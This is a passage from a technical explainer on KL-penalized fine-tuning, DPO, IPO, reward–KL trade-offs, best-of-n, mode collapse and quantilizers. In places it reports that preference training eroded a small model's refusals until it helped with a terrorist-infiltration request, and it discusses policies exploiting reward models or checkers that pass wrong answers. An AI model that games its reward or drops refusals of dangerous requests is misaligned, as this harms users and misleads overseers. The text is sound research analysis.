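The same interpretation applies to each token. The desirability of a prefix is the probability that the reference model will complete it with a good response, and the token rule is Bayes' theorem applied to the next token. Treating decisions this way is called control as inference. Todorov described a similar correspondence in a 2008 paper on control and estimation, where the probability of future measurements given the current state satisfies the same kind of backward equation as z, with the likelihood of each measurement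 in place of exp(r/β).

A probability can't exceed one, so the derivation requires rewards of zero or less. We can ensure this by subtracting a constant from every reward for a prompt, which leaves π* unchanged. In the example, subtracting 2 makes the likelihoods 1 for "Definitely no", 0.37 for the vague responses and 0.14 for "Definitely yes". We could then sample from π* without any training by drawing responses from the reference model and keeping each one with probability equal to its likelihood. We would keep about 47% of the responses.

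Korbak and colleagues use such procedures to separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. Filtering the reference model's samples and fine-tuning a new model can both approximate the same posterior. Fine-tuning is then a form of variational inference, which searches a family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. If the results are bad, the developer can ask whether the target was wrong or the approximation was poor.

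The reading also explains why the KL penalty preserves variety even when the reward is perfect, because the target is a full distribution, not just the highest-scoring responses. If the only requirement is that a chatbot never curse, the likelihood is 0 for responses with curses and 1 for all others, so the clean responses keep their original odds relative to one another.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning. In their account, maximizing reward without a divergence penalty makes language models degenerate. Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes KL(π* ‖ π), gets results comparable to penalized reinforcement learning, even though its objective isn't equivalent to maximizing a reward. They conclude that penalized reinforcement learning works because it approximates a good target distribution.

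The first half of this argument looks weaker now that several studies have reported better performance without the penalty. The control problem and the inference problem have the same solution, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer either framework. The Bayesian framework is more helpful for choosing a target, and the control framework for computing the value of an unfinished response.

The Bayesian reading also makes the strong assumption that the exponential of the reward behaves like a likelihood. A reward that is a log-probability meets this assumption at β = 1. But a score from a Bradley–Terry reward model predicts which of two responses would win a comparison, not the probability that a response is honest or harmless. Labelers also disagree about what they are judging. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF projects in which pairs of labelers agreed 68% and 72% of the time.

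The developer also partly chooses how strong the evidence is. Halving β squares every likelihood, as if the same evidence had arrived twice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that a weak KL penalty amounts to treating the evidence as close to absolute truth, while a strong one produces only a modest update. In ordinary Bayesian inference, a model of how the data arose would determine this strength. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

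### How next-token probabilities can contain the future

The tilted distribution scores complete responses, while a language model generates each token without access to later ones. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves that this restriction doesn't limit which distributions a model can represent.

An energy-based model scores each complete response, exponentiates the scores, and normalizes over all responses. An autoregressive model, the usual kind of language model, instead scores each possible next token, exponentiates these scores (called logits), and normalizes over the vocabulary.

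To convert the first kind into the second, we divide the score of a response among its tokens, writing c(s, a) for the share of token a after prefix s. If there is no natural division, the last token can receive the whole score. The logits are then

ℓ(s, a) = c(s, a) + L(s + a), where L(s) = log Σ_b exp(ℓ(s, b)),

with L = 0 after the end token. The term L(s + a) summarizes every possible continuation. Subtracting it from the logit recovers c(s, a), so each set of token scores corresponds to exactly one set of logits and the reverse. Both models then give every response the same probability.

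For the tilted distribution, the conversion gives

ℓ(s, a) = log π_ref(a|s) + V*(s + a)/β,

which is the token rule in logarithmic form. An exact next-token optimum therefore has to include the value of the future in its current logits. In the example, "Definitely" has a logit 0.43 higher than "Perhaps", even though the reference model gives both words the same probability and neither earns a reward by itself. The whole difference comes from words that the model hasn't generated yet.

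The conversion takes much more computation in one direction than in the other. Recovering token scores from the logits takes computation proportional to the response length times the vocabulary size. Computing the logits from the scores requires a sum over all continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length.

Blondel and colleagues tested the correspondence on artificial languages small enough for exact calculation. They trained one network to score complete sequences and another to predict the next token, both on the same data. Both networks reached the same minimum loss, and their losses were close throughout training. The logits of the next-token network also matched those of the best energy-based model after the conversion.

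The proof concerns an idealized model that can store a separate number for every combination of prefix and token. A real network has to compute these numbers with a limited set of shared parameters. Using only the text so far, it has to produce logits that reflect both the immediate score and the value of all possible futures. Blondel and colleagues bound the effect of errors in the logits, but the one-to-one correspondence doesn't guarantee that training will make those errors small.

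Optimality alone is also a weak property, because any language model is the exact optimum for some token-level reward, as Rafailov and colleagues proved in 2024. The claim that a model is optimal is informative only if we know which reward it is optimal for.

A path-finding task shows how far training can fall short of an optimum that is easy to write down. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the model must write out the one that reaches a given goal. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which next-token training taught models to pick the first step at random and then follow that path to its end, so with d paths they succeed 1/d of the time.

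With five paths, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and β = 0.1, the tilted distribution would pick the right first step more than 99.9% of the time. But in tests by Zhou and colleagues, fine-tuning with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, left accuracy at 1/d or lower. Their own method came close to perfect accuracy. It learns what rewards the reference model tends to earn from each prefix and applies the token rule to those estimates.

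## What reward does direct preference optimization recover?

The tilted distribution gives the best policy for a known reward. DPO uses the same formula in reverse. It treats the policy being trained as optimal for some reward, solves for that reward, and adjusts the policy until the reward fits the labelers' choices.

### Solving for the reward

Taking the logarithm of the tilted distribution and rearranging gives

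r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The first term needs only the probabilities that two models give to one response, which are easy to compute. The second needs a sum over every possible response, and estimating it by sampling is expensive. But labelers compare responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. Both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), so it cancels:

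P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β · log(π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β · log(π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x))).

DPO puts the policy in training, π, in place of π* and minimizes the average of

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)), where r̂(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with the policy's implicit reward r̂ in place of a separate network's score. Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The size of the step depends on a weight, σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)), which is close to one when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and close to zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

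In the earlier example about whether 91 is prime, β was 1 and log Z was 1.24. The optimal policy's implicit rewards are 0.76 for "Definitely no", −0.24 for both vague responses and −1.24 for "Definitely yes". These are the original rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, each minus 1.24. The gaps between rewards are unchanged, so the implicit reward gives the same choice probabilities, such as a 73% chance that "Definitely no" is preferred to "Perhaps no".

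With enough data, the labelers' choices alone determine the reward gaps between responses. If one response beats another 73% of the time, its reward is one unit higher, whatever the penalty coefficient β is. The coefficient determines how far the policy has to move to express that gap, since the log-odds between the two responses must shift by 1/β.

Adding a different constant to the reward for each prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy, so rewards that differ only in this way form a single class. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every class contains a reward of the form r̂, which is the member for which Z(x) = 1. A reward written as a log-ratio can therefore express any set of Bradley–Terry preferences, as long as the policy can represent any distribution.

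DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when no reward explains the labelers' choices exactly, provided that some finite reward fits those choices best. The recovered reward is then only the best Bradley–Terry fit to the preferences. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved that the optima match under this condition in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

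### Inferring rewards from an optimal controller

Control theorists had already studied a related problem, inverse optimal control, which is to infer a controller's costs from its behavior. Many reward functions can make the same behavior optimal in an ordinary MDP, but behavior reveals much more about the reward in a linearly solvable one, because the optimal probabilities depend on the desirabilities through a simple formula.

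For example, suppose the robot in the room would leave with probability 1/2 under the passive dynamics, but we observe that it leaves 81.6% of the time. The odds of leaving have risen from 1 to 4.44, so outside must be 4.44 times as desirable as the room. If we set the desirability of outside to 1, the room's is 0.225, and the average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics is 0.613. By the linear Bellman equation with β = 1, the room's reward is log(0.225/0.613) = −1, which matches the cost of 1 we originally gave it.

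For larger problems, Todorov finds the values that make the observed transitions most likely. Let N(s) be the number of observed transitions out of state s, and M(s) the number into it. Translated into rewards, the function to minimize is

L(V) = Σ_s N(s) · log Σ_s′ p(s′|s) · exp(V(s′)/β) − Σ_s′ M(s′) · V(s′)/β.

This function is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Once we have V, the linear Bellman equation gives the reward of each state. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, point out that this method never solves the control problem, which earlier methods had to solve again after each guess at the costs. They also show that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (2008) is the special case with uniform passive dynamics. On their grid-world test, the maximum-entropy method gave the same answer but took about 20 times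 as long.

That test used an ordinary MDP, which the method could only approximate, and exact visit frequencies instead of a finite sample. The inferred policy's cost was 6% higher than the optimal policy's on the smallest grid and 0.3% higher on the largest.

| | Inverse control | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Transitions made by a controller | Pairs of responses, with the better one marked |
| What must be optimal | The observed controller | The trained policy, for its own implicit reward |
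| Assumption about people | None beyond optimal control, if a person is the controller | Labelers choose according to Bradley–Terry |
| What must be known | The passive dynamics | The reference model's probabilities |
| Scale of the reward | Known only relative to β | Fixed by how consistently labelers choose |
| What remains undetermined | A constant added to all values, if the states are well connected | A constant for each prompt, if the comparisons are well connected |

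Inverse control would treat mistakes by a poor controller as evidence of its objective. DPO can learn from two bad responses, because it only requires the labeler to judge which is better. But it depends on a model of how people make choices. Its loss is convex in the rewards, but not in the weights of a neural network.

### Which token earned the reward?

Dvijotham and Todorov state that the policy determines the cost of every state. This was true for the robot because it could return to the room, which let us compare the room's desirability with that of the states that follow it. A text never returns to an earlier prefix, and each prefix can be reached from only one other. We can therefore tell from the policy how desirable the possible next tokens are relative to one another, but we can't compare desirability between different parts of the tree.

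In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues work out what this means for DPO. If r(s, a) is the reward for adding token a to prefix s, and V* counts only the value still to come, the optimal policy satisfies

β · log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s + a) − V*(s).

When we sum this equation along a response, the intermediate values cancel, as the desirabilities did earlier. This leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt, and the prompt's value cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. DPO's loss is therefore also correct for a problem with token-level rewards. The argument requires each token to lead to exactly one next prefix, so it doesn't carry over directly to environments with random transitions.

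The same cancellation hides the individual token rewards. Take any function Φ of prefixes that is zero for complete responses, and replace r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + Φ(s + a) − Φ(s).

Every total changes by the same amount, −Φ(x), where x is the prompt, so the optimal policy and the predicted preferences stay the same. The table shows three sets of token rewards for the question about 91, all with β = 1.

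| Token | Reward only at the end | Reward moved earlier | DPO's log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perhaps" | 0 | 1 | −0.24 |
| "yes" or "no" after "Perhaps" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Definitely" | 0 | 2 | 0.19 |
| "yes" after "Definitely" | 0 | −2 | −1.43 |
| "no" after "Definitely" | 2 | 0 | 0.57 |

The first two columns give every response the same total reward, and the third lowers each total by 1.24. Under all three, the optimal policy chooses "Definitely" with probability 0.607 and then chooses "no" after it with probability 0.881. The first column rewards "no" for being the right answer, while the second rewards "Definitely" and penalizes a wrong second word. Data on complete responses can't show which column is right, however much of it is collected.

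Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each set of optimal Q-values corresponds to exactly one set of token rewards. This is consistent with the ambiguity, because a language model's logits contain a free constant at every prefix. Raising all the logits at one prefix equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it raises the reward of every possible next token and lowers the reward of the prefix's last token by the same amount.

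DPO's log-ratios can still be useful for locating mistakes. In one test, researchers edited a summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary to 250k and the job to a management position. The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters singled out both errors and changed little elsewhere. The evidence is a handful of examples, and a low log-ratio means that a token made the response less promising than the prefix had been, not that a labeler gave that token a low reward.

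### When one response always wins

If labelers always prefer y₁ to y₂, the Bradley–Terry model requires σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) = 1, which no finite reward gap can satisfy. With an infinite gap, the optimal policy gives y₂ a probability of zero for every value of β. Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences become more certain.

Preferences can look certain in the data even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer y₁, three labelers will all choose it about half the time, and a dataset with only one label per pair makes every preference look certain. Predicting the winner with 99% confidence requires an implicit reward gap of 4.6. To produce that gap, the policy must shift the log-odds between the two responses by 4.6 relative to the reference model at β = 1, and by 46 at β = 0.1. A larger β therefore slows the policy's departure from the reference model,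 but the loss still keeps falling as the gap grows.

RLHF has the same problem in principle, since the best-fitting reward would also be infinite. In practice, developers regularize the reward model, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model.

They demonstrated the failure with three responses, one of which beat both others. They gave the policy a separate parameter for each response, trained it with DPO for 18,000 steps, and repeated the experiment ten times. The policy ended up always choosing the winner at every value of β they tried.

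Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses a response's average chance of winning as its reward. That chance lies between 0 and 1, so the gap can never be infinite. To write the loss, let h be the change in the log-odds of the winner against the loser:

h = log(π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x)) − log(π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)).

DPO minimizes −log σ(β · h), which keeps decreasing as h grows. IPO minimizes (h − 1/(2β))², which is smallest at h = 1/(2β). If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one always wins, the IPO policy chooses the winner 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1. The optimal probability under DPO is 100% in both cases.

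A drawback of IPO is that a response's reward depends on which responses it is compared with. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, and the reference model gives them equal probability. If the comparison pool contains A and B in equal numbers, their average win rates are 55% and 45%. If 80% of the pool consists of a terrible response that always loses, and A and B make up 10% each, the rates are 91% and 89%. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of producing A rather than B are 2.7 to 1 in the first case and only 1.2 to 1 in the second, although A still beats B 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry rewards of A and B would differ by the same amount in both cases. IPO also needs the comparisons to cover all the responses that the reference model can produce. If one of three responses never appears in the data, infinitely many policies minimize the loss.

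Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with up to four responses. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, compared IPO with DPO on Llama 3.1 8B. Before training, the model answered 25.4% of the questions in a difficult knowledge test correctly. After training on a general preference dataset, it answered 31.7% correctly with IPO and 27.1% with DPO. When they trained it on part of the test's own questions, the two methods scored almost the same, at 47.2% and 46.6%.

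### What the comparisons leave out

Todorov's method for inferring the values behind the car-parking controller could not infer values for states that no observed transition had reached. DPO has a similar problem with responses that nobody compared.

Suppose the reference model gives the winner and the loser of a comparison 10% probability each, and all other responses 80% together. One trained policy gives the winner 50% and the loser 5%. Another gives them 5% and 0.5%. The odds of the winner over the loser are 10 to 1 under both policies, so the DPO loss is identical. The second policy gives 94.5% of its probability to responses outside the data, up from 80% under the reference model, and the loss stays the same however it divides that probability among them. RLHF would at least score those responses with its reward model and apply its KL penalty to them.

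*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same derivation leads to exactly the same DPO loss when the KL penalty is replaced with one that sums only over the responses in the dataset. Under that weaker penalty, the optimal policy gives every compared response, including the winner, at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability. This requires only that some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as theirs, which is very likely when the data contain two responses per prompt. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

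Theorists describe this problem in terms of coverage, or how well the compared responses represent those a policy might produce. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026), DPO's guarantees require data that cover every policy it could learn. "Pessimistic" methods, which discount uncertain rewards, can compete with any policy that the data cover well. Many assume that the developer knows the distribution the responses came from, but popular datasets contain responses from other companies' models, whose probabilities are unavailable. Barla and colleagues instead train several DPO policies on separate parts of the data and favor responses that all of them give a high probability. Their method outperformed ordinary DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

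Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyzes a version of DPO that samples new pairs from the current policy each round. With a fixed dataset, the unavoidable error includes a coverage factor, which is large when the dataset rarely contains the responses the best policy would give. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) derives a better error bound for a method resembling RLHF, which samples from the policy during training, than for one resembling DPO.

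Good coverage isn't enough, because a real network can't represent every distribution. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of 1/3. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make A more likely only by making B less likely.

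If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO learns that A is one unit better than C. At β = 1, it sets θ close to 1, which gives A 67%, B 9% and C 24%. B, the best response, loses most of its probability, and the expected reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. This happens even with unlimited, unbiased data and perfect optimization. RLHF with the correct reward would move θ the other way, and so would DPO if most comparisons were between A and B. For a limited policy, the reward that DPO recovers depends on which pairs people compared.

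Their fix adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset, with a constraint that steers the policy toward the RLHF solution. In the test described above, it raised accuracy to 39.3% after general preference training and 52.0% after training on the test questions.

### When preferred responses become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement. Some of this decrease is consistent with the theory. In the example about 91, "Perhaps no" is preferred to "Definitely yes" 73% of the time, yet the optimal policy lowers its probability from 0.25 to 0.20 because "Definitely no" is even better.

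Rafailov and colleagues note that the average implicit reward over the reference model's own responses is −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which starts at zero and must become negative once the policy changes. Developers often create the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so this is roughly the average implicit reward of the preferred responses. In their experiments, the implicit rewards of preferred responses fell when training began with this fine-tuning and stayed above zero when it didn't.

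The theory doesn't explain why the model should also get worse. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs (passes through the data) and asked GPT-4 to compare its summaries with the reference model's. They also tested SquaredPO, a variant that uses a different divergence and in effect raises β for a response as its probability falls.

| Epochs of training | DPO's win rate against the reference model | SquaredPO's win rate |
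|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch of DPO, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, the figure was 4.21%. But SquaredPO hardly improved on the reference model at any point, so the experiment is stronger evidence that it prevents damage than that it improves the model. The penalty was also weak, with β = 0.01. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that handles both images and text, whose implicit reward for preferred responses rose at first, then fell markedly after about 1,000 steps of DPO.

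One likely cause is that responses share the network's parameters. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) examined single training steps and found that they made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, but also made other responses with a similar meaning more likely. In the same way, making a rejected response less likely can also make a similar preferred response less likely. Over a whole dataset, these side effects can outweigh the direct effects.

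When DPO makes preferred responses less likely, the responses that become more likely can matter more than the decline itself. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment by Razin and colleagues with Gemma 2B, a small model that at first refused to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency. DPO training moved probability away from its refusals, and the model began to comply.

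## How does the penalty set the trade between reward and the prior?

Developers using RLHF or DPO have to choose the penalty coefficient β, which affects how much reward the policy gains and how far it moves from the reference model. If the policy reaches the optimum, we can calculate both from the partition function Z.

### Reward and divergence from one function

The formulas are simplest in terms of λ = 1/β, which grows as the penalty gets weaker. For a single prompt, the partition function is

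Z(λ) = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(λ · r(y)).

Differentiating log Z puts a factor of r inside the sum, which produces the average reward under the tilted distribution. Differentiating again produces the variance of that reward:

d log Z/dλ = E_λ[r], d² log Z/dλ² = Var_λ[r].

A variance is never negative, so weakening the penalty never lowers the optimum's average reward. The divergence also follows from Z. The log-ratio of the tilted distribution to the reference model is λ · r(y) − log Z(λ), and averaging it gives

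KL = λ · E_λ[r] − log Z(λ).

The derivative of this expression is λ · Var_λ[r], so a small increase in λ raises the KL λ times as fast as it raises the reward. Near the optimum, each additional nat of KL therefore raises the reward by about 1/λ = β. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy moves away from the prior until another nat would add less than 0.1 to the reward.

As λ varies, the tilted distributions trace a curve of reward against KL divergence, called the reward–KL frontier. No policy lies above it, because a policy with the same divergence and more reward would have a higher objective value than the optimum.

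A developer can also choose the divergence and adjust β to reach it. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, notes that the best policy under a cap on KL is again a tilted distribution, with β set so that the policy's KL equals the cap. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first project to apply RLHF to language models worked this way. A controller raised β when the policy's KL was above a target and lowered it when the KL was below, changing β by at most 2% per update. Runs with different random seeds then ended at the same divergence, which made them easier to compare.

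### A pass/fail task

Suppose a program gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of 0, and the reference model succeeds 10% of the time. Then Z = 0.9 + 0.1 · exp(1/β), and the optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β).

| β | Success rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.96 |
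| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

The first 0.07 nats of KL raise the success rate by 13 percentage points, while the last 0.34 raise it by less than 6. The KL can't exceed ln 10 = 2.303 nats, which is its value for a policy that gives only correct answers and keeps them in their original proportions. More generally, as β approaches zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the best responses the reference model can produce, and its KL approaches log(1/p), where p is the reference model's probability of producing one of them. As β grows, the optimal policy approaches the reference model.

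There is no such limit when the reward has no maximum. Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with a reference distribution of several clusters of points on a plane and a reward that increases to the right. As the penalty weakens, the policy moves further and further right and loses the structure of the original clusters.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the reference model restricted to correct answers as the natural target for pass/fail tasks. The penalized objective only approaches this target, since its optimum still gives wrong answers some probability at every positive β. Minimizing KL(π ‖ target) directly doesn't work, because this divergence is infinite for any policy that can make a mistake. The paper suggests minimizing KL(target ‖ π) instead, which stays finite for an ordinary language model.

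The same β has very different effects on easy and hard prompts. At β = 0.5, a prompt with a 50% success rate rises to 88%, while one with a 0.1% success rate rises only to 0.7%. The harder prompt doesn't reach 50% until β falls to about 0.14. Using one β for every prompt divides a total KL budget efficiently, since the last nat adds the same reward on each prompt, but it leaves the hardest prompts nearly unchanged unless the penalty is weak.

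Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so multiplying every reward by five has the same effect as dividing β by five. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems at three ratios: 5,000, 2,000 and 200. Accuracy stopped improving earlier at higher ratios, but final accuracy was lower at lower ratios. All three ratios are far above those in the table, which never exceed 10. At any of the three, the exact optimum would almost always solve a prompt, even if the reference model solved it only once in a billion attempts. The differences in accuracy therefore reflect how training proceeded, and we can learn little about the optimum from them.

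### The square-root limit

Close to the reference model, the frontier has a simple shape. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model, a small λ raises the average reward by about λσ² and costs about λ²σ²/2 nats. Eliminating λ gives

reward gain ≈ σ · √(2 · KL).

Doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. If the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution, this formula is exact at every β.

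Mroueh proves that the right side is also an upper limit for any policy, provided that extreme rewards are no more common under the reference model than a normal distribution would allow. We can derive this from the maximum of the objective. No policy's objective value exceeds β · log Z, and the condition on extreme rewards means that log Z(λ) is at most λ times the reference model's average reward plus λ²σ²/2. Together, these give

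reward gain ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2

for every positive λ, and choosing λ = √(2 · KL)/σ makes the right side σ · √(2 · KL). In this more general setting, σ can be larger than the standard deviation. A value of ½ is enough for any reward between 0 and 1, so the pass/fail policy at β = 0.5, which gained 0.35, could not have gained more than 0.45 at the same KL.

A better training algorithm can't exceed this limit, but Mroueh points out that a different reference model might if it produces exceptionally good responses more often.

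### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling raises the reward without any training. It draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward.

To find its divergence, rank the reference model's responses from worst to best and let u be the fraction that rank below a given response. That response wins only if the other n − 1 draws all rank lower, which has probability u^(n−1), and any of the n draws could be the one that produced it. Best-of-n therefore makes the response n · u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives

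KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Each additional nat requires nearly three times as many samples for every answer, whereas a fine-tuned model generates only one response.

Mroueh proves that this formula is still an upper bound on the KL divergence when several responses can share a reward, although earlier papers often treated it as exact. The gap can be large. In the pass/fail task, best-of-100 almost always succeeds, and its true KL divergence is about 2.30 nats, while the formula gives 3.62.

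With only two possible rewards and ties broken at random, best-of-n is a tilted distribution. If the prior succeeds 10% of the time, best-of-10 succeeds 65% of the time, matching the optimal policy at β ≈ 0.35. With normally distributed rewards, best-of-n gains slightly less reward than the tilted distribution at the same KL. Best-of-16 raises the mean reward by 1.77 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 1.84 nats from the prior, while the tilted distribution raises it by 1.92.

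Mroueh also proves that best-of-n never lowers the average reward and, for bounded rewards, gives an upper bound on its divergence from the tilted distribution. The bound shrinks as n grows with everything else fixed, but it contains a factor that grows exponentially in 1/β, so it guarantees little when the penalty is weak.

### Does the optimum collapse onto a few answers?

Fine-tuned models often give less varied answers than their reference models. To see how much of this the objective itself asks for, we can compare two responses under the tilted distribution:

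π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

Equally rewarded responses keep their original proportions, whatever β is. Suppose the 10% of correct answers in the pass/fail task consist of a common solution at 9% and a rare one at 1%. At β = 0.1, they rise to about 90% and 10%. Both become about ten times as likely, so the common solution is still nine times as likely as the rare one.

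GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings make the optimum narrow, so even perfect training would lose variety. One reason is that the optimum keeps the reference model's bias between equally good answers, as in this example. The other is that a weak penalty magnifies small differences in reward. With β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by about 10⁴³. With β = 0.1, the same gap multiplies the odds by only 2.7. A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so a weak penalty can turn noise in the scores into a near-certain preference.

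When a rarer response has the higher reward, β determines which one the policy favors. In one simulation, the rewards were 0.75 and 1, and the reference model gave the worse response 6.7 times the probability of the better one. Under the optimal policy, the two are equally likely at β = 0.25/log 6.7 ≈ 0.13. The trained policy switched to favoring the better response as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

Other papers attribute mode collapse to different parts of the method. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) gives the usual explanation that training minimizes KL(π ‖ π*), and a policy that can't match the whole target does best under this measure by covering a few of its peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this applies to restricted models, such as a single bell curve, while a flexible model can match the target under either direction of the KL divergence. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level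 Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the maximization of expected reward and treats the KL term as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues instead that the penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives nonzero probability to every answer that the reference model can produce. The optimum does have this property, but it doesn't rule out collapse in practice, because a nonzero probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴³.

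The formula supports GX-Chen and colleagues' argument when rewards differ, but only partly when they are equal. Among equally rewarded answers, the optimal policy is exactly as varied as the reference model, so any further loss of variety must come from training. Reward alone wouldn't preserve this variety, because every way of dividing the same total probability among these answers earns the same expected reward.

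In their own experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one run ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the reference model already preferred. The optimum would have kept both numbers in the reference model's proportions, so a complete collapse went further than the objective required, unless the reference model almost never produced a 2.

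As a remedy, they change the rewards of all responses above a quality threshold. Let y₀ be the most common good response under the reference model. Every other good response y gets the reward

r(y₀) + β · (log π_ref(y₀) − log π_ref(y)).

In the example with two solutions, the rare one would get a reward of 1.22 instead of 1 at β = 0.1, and the optimal policy would give both the same probability. With the adjusted reward, many runs of the experiment with two numbers produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. On open-ended creative questions, the number of distinct answers rose from 3.88 to 4.14, a difference within the statistical error.

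The drawback of this remedy is that it removes the reference model's influence among all responses above the threshold. An oddly worded answer that the reference model would almost never write becomes as likely as a natural one, and so does a bad answer that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

### What closeness to the prior protects

Staying close to the reference model is useful if that model has good properties that the reward leaves out. For example, the reference model might almost never write dangerous instructions, and a developer may hope that a small KL divergence from it keeps them rare.

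Let ε be the reference model's probability of producing a bad output and δ the fine-tuned policy's. Sorting all responses into "bad" and "not bad" can only lower the divergence, so

δ · log(δ/ε) + (1 − δ) · log((1 − δ)/(1 − ε)) ≤ KL.

If ε is one in a million, δ can reach 4% at a KL of 0.41 nats and 20% at 2.30 nats under this inequality. A small KL is therefore a weak guarantee by itself, because it limits the average log-ratio, and all of the divergence can come from one kind of rare output.

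The optimum would do this only if the reward strongly favored the bad outputs. It makes a response exp(r/β)/Z times as likely as before, and Z is at least exp(r̄/β), where r̄ is the reference model's average reward. If no reward exceeds r_max, then

π*(bad) ≤ π_ref(bad) · exp((r_max − r̄)/β).

Pass/fail rewards allow a tighter bound. The optimum multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, and the total probability of those answers can't exceed one. If the prior's success rate is 10%, the factor is at most 10, however small β is. A wrong answer that the checker passes, with a prior probability of one in a million, can therefore rise to at most ten in a million.

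Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer to provide this kind of limit directly. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility, so it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, explains that if q is 0.1, any cost the utility function omits is at most 10 times as high in expectation as when sampling from the base distribution. Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies with such a guarantee.

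In the pass/fail task, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks randomly among the correct answers, which is also what the KL-penalized optimum does as β approaches zero. The two differ when rewards vary continuously. The table assumes normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1.

| Policy | Reward gain | KL (nats) | Largest increase in any response's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 10 times |
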